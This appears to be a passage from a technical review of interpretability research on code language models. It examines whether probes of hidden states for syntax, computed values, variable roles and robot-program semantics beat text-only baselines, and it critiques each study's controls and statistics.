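Sharma and colleagues also found signs that the models make some use of depth and distance. When they removed between 8 and 32 of the probes' directions from the queries and keys, the share of attention on the correct bracket fell by 0.78 to 0.89. The effect of an intervention depends on where it is made, even for the bracket that the model has to find. A linear probe identified that bracket in the hidden state with 100% accuracy, but removing the direction it used did far less damage than blocking attention. The probes' hidden states came from the final block, after attention had already found the bracket, so an intervention there could easily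 miss information that the model had used earlier. The models also had only two layers with one attention head each, and larger ones may combine several properties in ways that such a simple task doesn't require.

Interventions on code models can be just as sensitive to the researcher's choices. In *Causal Syntax Circuits in CodeLMs*, Kumar, Maity and colleagues (2026) looked for a small group of components behind the tendency to write Python when the prompt doesn't name a language. They tested five models against three other languages, 15 combinations in all. They found a group that beat random groups of the same size in one combination when the search could keep 12 components, and in six combinations when it could keep 40.

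## Syntax labels and program values that the text already gives away

Probes of code models get some of their highest scores on syntax, where the text is also most likely to reveal the label. The values a program computes are a harder test because they don't have to appear in its text.

### Constructs with their own keyword

*What, Where, and How* trained probes on Qwen2.5-Coder-7B for 24 Python constructs that have a keyword, such as `for`, `import` and `break`. It fit a separate logistic regression for each construct at each of the model's 28 layers, and accuracy was between 97.6% and 99.7% at every layer.

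The obvious shortcut is to check whether the keyword is in the text. The study blocks it by putting the keyword in both classes. Its negative examples, called checker prompts, contain the keyword but not the construct. Wilam (2026), in *CSP-Atlas*, introduced this method on a smaller model and gives five kinds of checker prompt for `break`:

| Checker prompt | Cue near the keyword |
| --- | --- |
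| `msg = "for break results"` | Quotation marks around the phrase |
| `x = 42 # break` | A `#` before it |
| `breakdown_count = 5` | More letters directly after it |
| `{"break": True}` | Quotation marks on both sides |
| `print("break time")` | A quotation mark before it |

In Python, `break` is a reserved word, so it is always a break statement when it occurs outside strings, comments and longer names. A rule that skips those three contexts labels every example correctly without parsing the code. A text classifier that uses pairs of adjacent tokens could learn most of this rule.

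The flat curve fits this explanation. The probes get the output of the feed-forward step at the prompt's last token, so information about a quotation mark or a `#` has to reach that position through attention. The first layer's attention step can be enough for this, whereas a property that took several steps to compute would usually become readable only after several layers. But we would also expect a flat curve if the model recognised simple constructs straight away, so the curve can't distinguish the two explanations by itself. Training a text classifier on the same prompts would be a more direct test, but the study compares its probes only with its own neuron-based method.

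The sizes of the two classes matter too. *CSP-Atlas* has 50 checker prompts per construct, but its 63,800 other prompts cover 43 types of syntax-tree node, about 1,480 per type. With classes that uneven, always guessing that the construct is present would be right about 97% of the time. *What, Where, and How* doesn't give the ratio when describing the probes. If the classes were equal, chance would be 50% and the scores would be far above it.

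Harder negative examples would help more than another layer-by-layer curve. The list comprehension `[x for x in items]` contains the keyword `for` but no `For` node, because Python's parser gives comprehensions their own node type. Similarly, `a if ok else b` contains the keyword `if` but no `If` node. Neither example has a quotation mark or a `#` that would reveal it as a negative.

The neuron-based method gives different results from the probes. It identifies neurons that respond to a construct but not to its keyword in a checker prompt. In Qwen, the share of these neurons peaks around layer 19 for Python. As expected, setting them to zero for `Import`, `Try`, `While` and `Assert` lowered the log-probability of the target more on real uses than on checker prompts, and by more than zeroing a random set of the same size. This failed for `Break`, where zeroing 362 neurons had an effect of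 −0.032, compared with −0.066 for a random set.

Constructs with fewer than about 20 such neurons showed no measurable effect, although their probes still scored above 97%. *What, Where, and How* concludes that the model represents these constructs through activations too weak for the neuron-based method to detect. A probe that relied on quotation marks and comment signs would produce the same result.

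### Node types, token by token

*Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs* runs node-type probes on individual tokens from programs in five languages, at every layer of two models. Accuracy is highest in the earliest layers. It falls to its lowest near layer 9 in Llama-3.1-8B and near layer 36 in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, then rises towards the output.

The study's explanation is that the early layers parse the surface of the code, the middle layers turn it into a more abstract representation, and the late layers restore the syntax needed to write code. The study supports the middle step with separate evidence that programs solving the same problem in different languages have similar average hidden states in the middle layers, which is also where the node-type probes do worst.

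However, the probe may only be mapping each token to its usual node type. The keyword `for` nearly always belongs to a loop and `+` to a binary operation, so the probe's accuracy would rise and fall with how easily it can identify the token. The models that Rizwan and colleagues studied showed a similar dip in how easily the token could be identified, although the low point was around the middle of the network, and layer 9 of Llama's 32 is well before that. One could check this by training a second probe at each layer to predict the token itself and comparing the two accuracy curves.

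This might also explain why one study's curve is flat and the other's is U-shaped. Choosing among many node types takes more detail than distinguishing two classes of prompt, which needs only a coarse feature that can remain readable after the token's exact identity has faded. But the studies also used different models and readout positions, so this is only a guess.

### What the early suites compared their probes with

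In the first dedicated probing study of code models, Karmakar and Robbes compared three models trained on code with BERT, a baseline trained on English text. BERT did much better than they had expected.

| Model | Node type | Misspelled type name | Cyclomatic complexity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Guessing | 5% | 50% | 10% |
| BERT | 89.9% | 86.9% | 42.7% |
| CodeBERT | 89.5% | 93.9% | 41.4% |
| CodeBERTa | 92.6% | 90.1% | 40.8% |
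| GraphCodeBERT | 85.5% | 97.2% | 46.7% |

BERT beat two of the three code models at naming the node type. Karmakar and Robbes doubted that BERT knew much about code and thought it more likely that the code models had encoded these properties less well than expected. A third possibility is that the task needs little knowledge of code. A model trained on English can also record which tokens are present, and the probe learns from its training data which tokens go with each of the 20 node types.

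The misspelling task, which is meant to test semantics, can be solved from the text alone. The altered programs contain strings such as `flaot` instead of `float`, and checking against a list of Java's type names would catch them. Code models had a clear advantage, and GraphCodeBERT's probe did better with 100 examples than BERT's with 10,000. Training on code evidently made the misspelling much easier for a probe to detect. The difference between the models is real, but it could come from familiarity with the correct spelling.

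Troshin and Chirkova tried to find a strong simple baseline for each of their eight tasks. The error rates below are for the encoder of CodeT5, a model trained on code:

| Task | Baseline | Probe's error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Path to a token in the syntax tree | Most frequent path for that token | 1.3% |
| Depth of the syntax tree | Linear regression on the number of tokens | 0.87 levels |
| Whether a variable is declared | Always "declared" | 1.4% |
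| Data flow between two tokens | Most frequent answer for that pair of tokens | 16.1% |
| Name of a hidden variable | TF-IDF on the whole snippet | 16.2% |
| Whether a variable is the wrong one | TF-IDF on the whole snippet | 4.6% |
| Whether a solution is correct | TF-IDF on the whole snippet | 22.8% |
| Whether code is readable | TF-IDF on the whole snippet | 24.7% |

The probes beat the baseline on every task, but only narrowly on correctness and readability. Troshin and Chirkova conclude that the models know basic properties of code but lack a deeper understanding of its meaning. The two narrow results are also the least certain, since the correctness data are 934 submissions to one contest problem and the readability data are 200 functions.

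The wide gaps are harder to interpret because the baselines use different amounts of text. The lookup for tree paths uses the token but none of its neighbours, so it has the same weakness as a probe on the embedding layer. TF-IDF uses the whole snippet but ignores token order, so it is a weak baseline for detecting a wrong variable, where the position of the name matters more than its presence.

The declaration task has the weakest baseline, because always answering "declared" uses no text at all. It is right about 90% of the time, according to Karmakar and Robbes (2023), in *INSPECT*. CodeT5's probe removes 86% of the remaining errors, which sounds like good evidence that the model keeps track of where each variable is valid. But here is the example that Troshin and Chirkova give of an undeclared variable:

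```java
int x = 0;
if (x == 0) { int y = x; }
System.out.println(y);
```

The closing brace ends the block in which `y` exists. In the valid version, the print statement is inside the block and follows a semicolon. A text classifier given only the token before the print statement would get both versions right. It would make mistakes when the brace closed some other block, but a variable can go out of scope only if a block has closed since its declaration, so the cue should often work.

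Troshin and Chirkova also masked parts of the code to find out what the probes depended on. Masking punctuation lowered performance the most on nearly all tasks, and brought PLBART, another code model, down to BERT's level or below. Masking keywords such as `for` and `if` had little effect, so these probes didn't depend mainly on keywords, which was the shortcut suggested for the 24 constructs. The effect of punctuation fits either explanation, because brackets and semicolons are nearby cues and also mark the structure that a parser would need.

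### Names without programs and counts without context

*INSPECT* expanded the first study to 15 tasks and eight code models, again with BERT and random guessing as baselines. On eight tasks, either fewer than half the code models clearly beat BERT or the results were mixed. *INSPECT*'s most useful results for judging text cues come from two single-token tasks.

One task gives the model an identifier with no surrounding program and asks whether it names a package, a class, a method or a variable. The best probe, on CodeBERT, was right 79.5% of the time, compared with 67.8% for BERT and 25% for guessing. The spelling of a Java name therefore often indicates its role, since programmers write class names like `ArrayList` differently from method names like `getName`. A probe for the same four roles inside real programs would need to score well above 80% to show that the context contributed.

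The other task sorts keywords, operators and symbols into ten groups. Karmakar and Robbes kept some members of each group out of training, so memorising each word's group would not help. A probe might learn about primitive types from `int` and `double`, then have to recognise `float`. The best code model still reached 79.2%, and BERT reached 54.0%. Accuracy was generally highest in the first layer, which suggests that the probe relied on similarities between the words themselves. A baseline with pretrained token embeddings could also use these similarities.

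On tasks about a whole method, probes can score low even when the text gives away the answer, so a text baseline could be far ahead. One task is to predict how many different operators the method contains. A few lines of code can count them exactly, but the best probe was right only 24.0% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Another is to predict cyclomatic complexity, which counts independent paths through a method and is closely related to the number of branching words such as `if` and `while`. The best probe reached 39.5%. These probes used one summary vector for the entire method, and apparently that vector doesn't keep exact counts in a form that a linear probe can read.

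Karmakar and Robbes worried that method length could help with the complexity tasks, but they argue that its influence was limited because PLBART was among the best at predicting length (86.7%) and among the worst at predicting complexity (25.1%). This is a sensible check on length, but it doesn't cover other cues, such as whether the method contains any branching word, and the models were much better at recognising a count of zero than at telling other counts apart.

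### Values in executed Python

A program's text can reveal a set of candidate answers for a computed value without showing which one is right. Ravulapalli and Chadha probed for a variable's final value using reference solutions to two sets of Python problems, MBPP and HumanEval.

The target, set before the test, was twice vocabulary chance, which is the 0.10 accuracy expected from guessing among all possible values. Probes on three of the four models passed, with accuracies of roughly 0.28 to 0.37, or 2.8 to 3.7 times chance. However, they did only about as well as the present-set baseline of 0.31, at 0.9 to 1.2 times its accuracy.

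The probes predicted the executed value about twice as often as the most recent value (0.25 compared with 0.12), so they weren't just copying it. This shows some sensitivity to the program, but guessing among the values in the prompt would have done at least as well overall.

The method can beat the stricter baseline when the answer is written in the prompt and the model only has to match it to a name. Ravulapalli and colleagues used artificial prompts that pair eight entities with eight tasks. On trials that the model got wrong, the median probe accuracy across 14 models was 0.29, compared with 0.125 for guessing among the tasks. The accuracies are similar to those on executed code, but the baseline is less than half as high.

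Ravulapalli and Chadha also tried to correct the models' errors on executed code with the value the probe had decoded, and compared this with a deliberately wrong value. The decoded value did better in the clearest case, a DeepSeek model (0.49 compared with 0.33). But the wrong value also repaired errors in every model, whereas it had done harm in all 18 runs on artificial tasks, as expected if the model uses the content of the correction. A successful repair on real programs is therefore poor evidence that the probe had found the right value.

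### What a value was and what it became

Two other tests separate the computed answer from something written in the prompt. In the Boxes task, a text states what each box contains and then describes moving things between boxes. Probes of the hidden states recovered the initial contents, which the text states, with an accuracy of 0.54 to 0.87, but the contents after the moves, which have to be computed, with an accuracy of only 0.00 to 0.29.

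This comparison is more informative than a score on one label because the initial and final contents are the same kind of answer. A researcher who probed only boxes whose contents never changed would get high scores and might conclude that the model keeps track of the boxes.

CRUXEval-O asks a model to predict the output of a Python function for a given input. At the position where the answer should go, the probes recovered the input at 12.7 to 16.0 times chance and the output at 2.7 to 5.1 times chance. Some functions return part of their input, so copied text could explain why the output probes beat chance. The two ranges are directly comparable only if the inputs and outputs had about the same number of possible values.

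The main CRUXEval-O test was whether probes could recover the right output when the model gave the wrong one. It did not establish an advantage in any of four models, but each model made only 7 to 12 errors, and the plan had required at least 40. With 12 errors and a true accuracy of 0.5, a 95% interval would be about ±0.28. Ravulapalli and Chadha rightly conclude that the test had too little data, not that the information is absent.

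Selecting only outputs that don't appear in the prompt would remove the copying problem, but many of the remaining answers are empty lists, empty strings or Booleans, so there are too few different values for a good test.

### The contrary result: tracked Python state

Probes did much better in one test in the same paper, where six models had to follow a variable's value through Python programs and the correct value did not appear in the prompt. When a model answered wrongly, the probes recovered the correct value at a rate of 5.8 to 9.3 times 1/K. They also favoured the correct value over the most recent one by a factor of 5.5.

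The multiples imply that K is at least 10 here, since accuracy can't exceed 1, but the paper's main experiments have 6 or 8 candidates. If the answer is absent from the prompt, guessing among the values in the prompt would never be right. K therefore presumably counts all possible answers, although the paper calls 1/K the present-set baseline here too. If so, the fair comparison is with the 2.8 to 3.7 times vocabulary chance on executed code, and the tracked-state probes are still well ahead.

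The answer was not in the text, so a probe could not succeed just by detecting a copy of it, but it might still rely on other text cues. If the programs are short and similar, a text classifier could learn that `x = 3` followed by `x = x + 1` goes with 4. Testing such a classifier on programs with new combinations of numbers and operations would show how well these cues predict the answer. Still, this result is the paper's best evidence that a hidden state can contain a computed value.

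This result is weaker evidence that the models encode more information than appears in their outputs. The model ranked the right value second in 29% to 41% of cases, and the probe did not beat the model's own output scores in any of the six models. These trials are all errors, so the model's accuracy on them is zero by definition and almost any probe looks good by comparison.

Ravulapalli and Chadha give a small example of the problem. Suppose the answer Z is 0 or 1, and the model gives answer 0 a score of 0 and answer 1 a score of Z − 2. The model always chooses 0, so it is wrong whenever Z is 1. A probe that reads Z is right on every one of these errors, but the second score also reveals Z exactly, since it is −2 when Z is 0 and −1 when Z is 1. The output therefore contains the information, and the model's only failure is in how it ranks the answers.

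The results don't all cover the same trials:

| Test | Result | Trials |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Executed Python | 2.8–3.7 times vocabulary chance on three of four models; 0.9–1.2 times the present-set baseline | Presented among tests on model errors, with no separate count |
| Boxes | 0.54–0.87 for initial contents; 0.00–0.29 for tracked contents | Presented among tests on model errors, with no separate count |
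| CRUXEval-O, correct output | No established advantage in four models | 7–12 model errors |
| CRUXEval-O, input and output | 12.7–16.0 and 2.7–5.1 times chance | No separate count |
| Tracked Python state | 5.8–9.3 times 1/K | Errors by six models |

If the executed-code figures cover only errors, they provide little evidence about programs that the models got right. The models answered 70% to 75% of the executed-code questions correctly, and their hidden states may well be more informative for those questions.

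Some of the paper's material is also hard to reproduce because the release lacks the programs that generated several OLMo-2 results, and the revised source package is not yet in the public repository. The missing programs concern declared pairs and training checkpoints, so their absence doesn't directly undermine the value tests. Ravulapalli and Chadha limit their claims to declared pairs and the tracked-state result. They say a decisive test would need answers absent from the prompt, enough errors, and a comparison with the model's output scores.

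### Other probes for values

In other studies of computed values, the program text could also give away the answer. Besides probing, *From Brewing to Resolution* moves the hidden state into a prompt without the code and checks whether the rest of the model can still produce the answer. If it can, the later layers didn't need further access to the program. But the answer is a single digit, and the state could contain a digit copied from the code. The present-set baseline would be useful here too, especially for programs with only two or three different digits.

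*CodeRL+* (2025) uses linear regression to predict the final values of numerical variables from the hidden state at each variable's last occurrence. It divides each HumanEval problem into versions with one input-output example each, and puts 80% of the versions in the training set and 20% in the test set. Every problem with enough versions therefore appears in both sets, so a probe could learn which values are typical of a problem and its variables. The study compares three models this way, but each model writes its own code. A lower error for one could mean that its hidden states follow execution better, or that its programs contain values that are easier to predict. A text-based regression on each model's programs, with the same split, would help separate these explanations.

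## Variable roles and simulated worlds: changing the program to separate text from behaviour

In ordinary programs, the text and the behaviour agree, so a probe can get the same score using either one. Two studies separate them. Vasson and colleagues edit real programs so that a variable behaves differently while most of the text stays the same. Jin and Rinard keep the text unchanged, change what the instructions mean, and check whether a new probe can learn the new behaviour equally well.

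### What a variable role is

A variable's role describes how its values develop as the program runs. The idea comes from the psychology of programming, where Jorma Sajaniemi drew up a list of eleven roles, originally for textbook programs. These three come up most often below:

- A stepper goes through values that are predictable from the start, like a loop counter.
- A gatherer builds up a result from individual values, like a running total.
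- A most-wanted holder keeps the best value found so far, like the lowest price in a list.

In the `total_price` program from the first section, `total` is a gatherer. Changing one line of the loop gives it a different role:

| Line in the loop | Role of `total` |
| --- | --- |
| `total = total + p` | Gatherer |
| `total = total + 1` | Stepper |
| `total = max(total, p)` | Most-wanted holder |
| `total = p` | Most-recent holder, which keeps the latest value |

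The first two lines both add something to `total`, so detecting the plus sign is not enough to tell a gatherer from a stepper. The literal `1` is a clue here, but `total = total + step` could be either, depending on where `step` comes from. Programmers can also write the same role in different ways. For example, a most-wanted holder may use `max`, or an `if` statement that replaces the old value when a better one appears.

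Vasson and colleagues label variables with automatic rules that use a graph of each file's syntax, control flow and data flow. For a most-wanted holder, the rules require a comparison between the variable and a candidate, then a replacement that depends on the comparison. All other assignments to the variable must also fit the role.

To check the rules, a human annotator labelled 660 variables. The roles assigned by the rules were correct 85.5% of the time, and the rules found 67.8% of the roles that the annotator identified. For most-recent holders, these figures were only 66.7% and 46.7%. The sample was deliberately difficult, with many variables whose names suggested a role that the rules had not assigned, so the error rates for the whole corpus could be quite different. When the rules miss a role, the variable can end up among the negative examples, and a probe that recognises the role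 is then marked wrong. The rules also describe patterns in code, so a probe can score well by learning those patterns.

### Matched pairs and two text baselines

Some roles are easy to recognise from the text. A walker moves through a data structure, as `tag` does in `for tag in tags`. Only about 1% of variables in the full corpus are walkers, but a text classifier applied to the nearby code identified them with an average precision of 0.882. It reached 0.099 for followers, which keep an earlier value of another variable. Followers are much rarer, so the two figures are not directly comparable, but both are far above chance.

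To make crude cues less useful, Vasson and colleagues pair each variable that has a role with one that lacks it, in the same programming language and with the same kind of declaration. They also favour pairs with similar names and surrounding code, including the numbers of loops, branches, assignments and calls. The test set has 4,238 of these pairs in C, C++, JavaScript and Python.

The study inserts an extra mention of the variable after the relevant statement, for example with `print(total)`, and uses that mention as the readout position. It uses four layers from each of five models with 2 to 12 billion parameters. Its main probes, called residual probes, are linear and take the hidden state directly from the residual stream. The two text baselines use character n-grams, one of the variable's name and the other of the code prefix. The study averages scores over the four layers, so the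 probes' scores aren't inflated by picking the best layer on the test data.

The residual probes beat both baselines for every role and every model. Their mean average precision is 0.90, where chance is 0.50. For most-wanted holders, however, the text baseline, which uses only the code prefix, reaches 0.90 and the probes reach 0.95, so the baseline accounts for 0.40 of the probes' 0.45 gain over chance. This is plausible, since `max(` or a comparison followed by an assignment often comes just before the readout position.

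The residual probes' lead over the code baseline is larger on average across roles. In a subset with 100 pairs per role, the probes have AUROCs between about 0.88 and 0.90, while the baseline has 0.740. Most-wanted holders therefore seem unusually easy to recognise from text. If only this role had been tested, a reader could easily have concluded that the hidden states add little, but reporting only the average would have hidden the exception.

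### Edits that change the role

The matched pairs compare different variables, which can differ in many ways besides role. Counterfactual edits allow a closer comparison because both versions come from the same program. In one example from Vasson and colleagues, changing `total += result` to `total = result` turns a gatherer into a most-recent holder. In another, a variable that grew by a fixed step grows instead by an amount that depends on the data.

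The test has 1,698 pairs of an original and an edited program. A probe succeeds on a pair if it gives the original a higher score for the role, and a tie counts as half a success. The probes were trained on the matched pairs, so they could not have learned to recognise edited code.

| Predictor | Paired accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Residual probe | 0.813–0.877 |
| Code prefix | 0.750 |
| Variable name | 0.500 |

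The ranges are across the five models. The name baseline scores exactly 0.500 because the edits don't change the name, so every pair is a tie. The code baseline scores much higher because changing the behaviour also changes the text. If `+=` is more common before gatherers than before other variables, a classifier that counts character sequences will usually give the original a higher score than the edited version.

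The residual probes make 25% to 51% fewer errors than the code baseline. Chance is unlikely to explain this. If the pairs were independent, the standard error for an accuracy of 0.750 would be about one percentage point, well below the smallest lead of 6.3 points. The real uncertainty is larger because some pairs come from related files and every role counts equally, even those with few pairs.

Edited code might also look slightly unnatural, which could lower a probe's score for any role. One could check this by making edits of about the same size that preserve the role. If these edits lowered the scores just as often, the paired accuracy would be weak evidence that the probe detects behaviour.

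The labels for the edited programs come from language models, which reviewed both versions of each one. In the final round, GPT-5.6 Terra settled 333 undecided cases and accepted 330. The reviewers could see the proposed labels, and the review did not include running the programs or an independent human check. Wrong labels would probably reduce the accuracy of both the probes and the text baseline, though perhaps not equally.

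### Better ranking than classification

The same probes do badly when used for yes-or-no decisions. Vasson and colleagues chose a threshold for each probe on validation data and applied it unchanged to the edited programs. At those thresholds, the residual probes assigned 68% to 71% of the edited variables the role that the edit had removed.

Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on originals and edited versions, was only 0.610 to 0.637. This is compatible with a paired accuracy above 0.8, because the probe can rank a pair correctly and still classify both versions as gatherers. With a threshold of 0.5, for example, this happens if the original scores 0.9 and the edited version scores 0.7.

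This is probably because an edit leaves many helpful cues in place. After `total += result` becomes `total = result`, the variable is still called `total`, still starts at zero and is still inside a loop. A linear probe adds up the evidence, and one changed line may not outweigh the rest. A higher threshold might help, because the validation pairs contained few negatives that looked so much like positives. But paired accuracy compares each program only with its own edited version, so it doesn't show whether a single threshold would work for all programs.

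Bugs are often small changes like this. If a programmer mistakenly writes `=` instead of `+=`, a tool that relied on these probes would probably still label the variable a gatherer. Detecting such changes is a harder test than beating a text classifier, and the study's best probes don't pass it.

### Sparse autoencoders against the text baseline

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that converts a hidden state into a long list of feature values, nearly all zero, and then approximately reconstructs the hidden state from that list. Researchers hope individual features will correspond to concepts people can understand. Vasson and colleagues tested single features, combinations of 64 features, and linear probes on the reconstructed hidden states.

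| Predictor | Paired accuracy | Compared with the code prefix (0.750) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Residual probe | 0.813–0.877 | Above in all five models |
| Probe on the rebuilt hidden state | 0.739–0.784 | Below at one end, above at the other |
| Probe on 64 features | 0.722–0.753 | Mostly below or about equal |
| Single feature | 0.622–0.713 | Below in all five models |

No single feature, averaged over the roles, does as well as counting character sequences in the code. Combining features helps, but the rebuilt hidden states still do 4.0 to 12.3 percentage points worse than the originals, and the 95% confidence intervals for the difference exclude zero for all five models. The autoencoders evidently lose some of the information that distinguishes an original program from its edited version.

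The feature descriptions can make the results look better than they are. In Gemma 3 4B, the feature that best predicts most-wanted holders is described as "highest or lowest extremes". It responds to code that finds a minimum, but also to an English sentence about finding the lowest fares. The best feature for one-way flags, two-valued variables that change at most once, is described as "boolean data types".

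| Role | AUROC on matched pairs | AUROC on edited pairs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Most-wanted holder | 0.848 | 0.474 |
| One-way flag | 0.949 | 0.354 |
| Stepper | 0.764 | 0.536 |

The flag feature is nearly perfect on the matched pairs but worse than chance on the edited ones. It would make sense for a feature that responds to Boolean values to do this, since an edited flag is usually still a Boolean. An edit that lets the flag switch back, for example, might add another `True` or `False` and make the feature respond more strongly. The feature's description may be accurate, but it describes a topic in the code rather than the variable's role.

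### Renaming the variable

The opposite test changes the name and keeps the behaviour. For 100 pairs per role, Vasson and colleagues gave both variables a neutral name throughout and scored them again without any retraining.

| Predictor | AUROC before renaming | AUROC after renaming |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Residual probe | 0.6–1.7 points higher | 0.878–0.887 |
| Code prefix | 0.740 | 0.723 |
| Variable name | 0.602 | 0.492 |

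After renaming, the name baseline drops to chance, as expected. The residual probes lose very little, so they can't depend mainly on the target's name. But the code baseline, which uses only text, loses just 1.7 points. A probe can therefore lose little from renaming even if it relies entirely on other textual cues, such as operators, comments and the names of other variables.

The renaming also changes more decisions than the small drop in AUROC suggests. With fixed thresholds, the residual probes' predictions change for 10.8% of positives and 12.4% of negatives. Some changes correct earlier mistakes, so balanced accuracy falls only from 0.830 to 0.809.

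Misleading names, which provide evidence for the wrong answer, lowered the scores of Gorgone and Carcassi's type probes by 9 to 23 points. Neutral names are probably an easier test because they only remove a cue.

### The effect of the readout position

For one layer of each model, Vasson and colleagues trained separate probes at three positions and tested them on the edited pairs.

| Readout position | Paired accuracy |
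| --- | --- |
| The variable's own name in the statement | 0.495–0.594 |
| End of the statement | 0.790–0.915 |
| The inserted mention | 0.856–0.920 |

In `total += result`, the variable's own name comes before the part that the edit changes, so the hidden state at the name is the same in both versions and the result must be a tie. The low scores at the name therefore don't show that the models fail to represent roles.

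At the end of the statement, without any inserted code, the probes still score above the code baseline's 0.750 in every model. This addresses the concern that the inserted mention, `print(total)`, might prompt the model to collect information it would not otherwise have collected. The baseline had almost the same text available, apart from the inserted mention.

### What the lead over the text baseline supports

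The probe's lead is good evidence that variable roles are easier to recover linearly from the hidden states than from character counts. It holds for all eleven roles, for five models, and on edited programs, with the text cut off at the right place. Few studies of code models have controlled for text this carefully.

It is weaker evidence that the models track how each variable behaves. The code baseline has up to 30,000 features and, on average, fewer than 500 training pairs per role. It ignores position, so it can't connect a `+=` to the target variable except through short sequences that contain part of the name. It learned its weights from entire prefixes, in which most assignments concern other variables. A classifier restricted to the last statement, with the target's name replaced by a placeholder, might do much better on the edited pairs, since the edit is often in that statement.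 Pretrained token embeddings would be another useful baseline.

The probes' AUROC for steppers also varies between languages, from 0.682 in JavaScript to 0.972 in Python, which suggests that the probes use textual cues. Python programmers often write steppers as `for i in range(...)`, which is easy to recognise. Running a text baseline on each language separately would show whether its AUROC varies in the same way.

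The models are much less accurate when asked directly. Vasson and colleagues gave twelve models a role's definition, eight worked examples and a program, and asked whether a variable had the role. The best model, Gemma 3 27B, was right 72.1% of the time, with an average precision of 0.772. The probes reached 0.90 on smaller models, though on a different set of pairs. The models may represent more than they can report. The probes may also have learned quirks of the labelling rules from thousands of examples, while the prompted models had only eight.

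There is also little evidence that the models use this information to write code. When Vasson and colleagues removed role-related feature directions from three Gemma models, the role disappeared from the generated program in 45% to 70% of cases, but the role disappeared and the program passed its tests in only 2% to 8%. This combined outcome was 1.3 to 3.7 percentage points more common than with random features, and the confidence intervals for the differences all included zero. In a smaller experiment with probe directions and single features, they limited how many correct programs the intervention could break and chose its strength within that limit. The best strength was zero in 10 of 11 combinations of model and role.

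### A robot whose instructions change meaning

Editing a program changes its text as well as its behaviour, so a text classifier can always use the differences in text. Jin and Rinard avoid this by changing only the labels.

They trained a transformer with 350 million parameters from scratch on 500,000 programs for a robot on an 8 × 8 grid. The programs use five instructions (`move`, `turnRight`, `turnLeft`, `putMarker` and `pickMarker`) and have no loops or conditions. In the training text, each program follows five examples of the grid before and after it runs, and the model learns to write a program that fits the examples. By the end of training, 92.4% of its programs did.

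The training text never includes the state of the grid between two instructions, so these intermediate states are a natural target for a probe. As the model writes a program, the probe takes the hidden state averaged over all layers and predicts the robot's direction, its position relative to the start, and whether it faces an obstacle. Jin and Rinard score the probe by the geometric mean of the three accuracies.

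The alternative explanation, which Jin and Rinard call the syntactic record hypothesis, is that the probe itself interprets a stored copy of the text. This resembles Kunz and Kuhlmann's context-only hypothesis, but it allows the probe to interpret the whole text rather than just a few neighbouring words.

To test it, they follow these steps:

1. Store the model's hidden states and the programs it writes.
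2. Give the instructions new meanings and run the same programs again from the same starting grids, which produces new labels.
3. Train a new probe to predict the new labels from the old hidden states.
4. Compare its score with that of the original probe.

They use two sets of new meanings. In the "flip" version, `turnLeft` and `turnRight` trade places. In the "adversarial" version, every instruction changes: `turnRight` moves the robot forward, `move` and `putMarker` turn it left, and `turnLeft` and `pickMarker` turn it right. A robot that starts out facing north, with no obstacles nearby, would behave like this:

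| Instruction | Original meaning | Flip | Adversarial |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `turnRight` | Faces east | Faces west | Moves one space north |
| `move` | Moves one space east | Moves one space west | Turns to face west |
| `move` | Moves another space east | Moves another space west | Turns to face south |

### Why a stored record should work for both meanings

The direction of the robot shows the logic. Number the directions clockwise, with north as 0, east as 1, south as 2 and west as 3. Let s be the starting direction, R the number of right turns so far and L the number of left turns. With the original meanings, the direction is

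d = s + R − L (mod 4)

where mod 4 means that the count starts again at 0 after 3. With the flipped meanings, it is

d′ = s − R + L (mod 4)

If the hidden state is only a record of the text, a probe has to compute R − L in the first case and L − R in the second. These are equally difficult, because any probe for d has a counterpart for d′ with left and right turns swapped. If the record stores both instructions equally clearly and both are equally common, the two probes should be equally accurate.

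Now suppose that the model has computed d and the hidden state no longer holds a readable list of turns. The original probe only needs to read d. The new probe has to calculate

d′ = 2s − d (mod 4)

The new probe can't work out d′ from d alone. If a robot that now faces east started facing north and turned right, d′ is west, but if it has faced east all along, d′ is east. The probe must therefore combine the current direction with the starting one, which is harder for a linear classifier. A lower score under the new meaning is evidence that the hidden state contains more than a neutral record of the text.

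### The results

Jin and Rinard trained linear probes and probes with one or two hidden layers. These are the scores, in per cent, for the state after the instruction that the model is about to write:

| Probe | Original | Flip | Adversarial |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 63.2 | 57.3 | 53.1 |
| One hidden layer | 79.1 | 76.7 | 66.7 |
| Two hidden layers | 82.3 | 80.6 | 76.1 |

Probes score higher with the original meanings in every row, and also for states one or two instructions earlier or later, with all three kinds of probe. The adversarial scores are lower than the flip scores. This is expected if the new probe has to translate from the original state, because the flipped path is mostly a mirror image of the original one and so is easier to translate.

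The changes during training are also consistent with this. At one early checkpoint, the model answered every request with nine consecutive `pickMarker` instructions. Probes can score well on such repetitive programs without any information from the model, and the flip probes scored about as well as the original ones. A gap between the two appeared later, when the share of correct programs rose from 25% to over 90%. Over the second half of training, this share accounted for 87% of the variation in the gap for the linear probe.

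Jin and Rinard conclude that the model's hidden states reflect what the instructions do. An earlier abstract, *Evidence of Meaning in Language Models Trained on Programs*, presented the results more strongly, as evidence that language models can learn meaning. The published paper mostly refers to the formal semantics of programs, which is narrower and fits the experiment better.

### The final grid is also in the prompt

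The argument that both meanings are equally easy to recover from the text is incomplete, because the prompt includes the program's output grids, which follow the original meanings. An output that shows the robot in the eastern half of the grid helps to predict its earlier positions under the original meanings but may mislead a probe for the flipped ones. The original probe could therefore do better even with only a plain record of the whole prompt.

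Jin and Rinard ran a version of the experiment that bears on this. They replaced the output grids with empty ones and made the model process the correct program. The next instruction is then hard to predict, so the fairest comparison uses the state one instruction earlier. The table gives the original probe's lead, in percentage points:

| Probe | Flip, outputs shown | Flip, outputs blank | Adversarial, outputs shown | Adversarial, outputs blank |
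| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 4.5 | 0.7 | 9.7 | 9.1 |
| One hidden layer | 1.9 | 0.3 | 10.1 | 15.1 |
| Two hidden layers | 1.7 | 0.1 | 3.2 | 4.8 |

Without the outputs, the lead over the flip version almost disappears. Jin and Rinard point out that the model was never trained on empty outputs, so its hidden states may be less informative here. They add that the flipped state is often easy to infer from the original one. The linear probe's small lead also grew as the model learned to write correct programs. But the two meanings are closest to symmetrical in this comparison, and it gives little reason to reject the syntactic record hypothesis.

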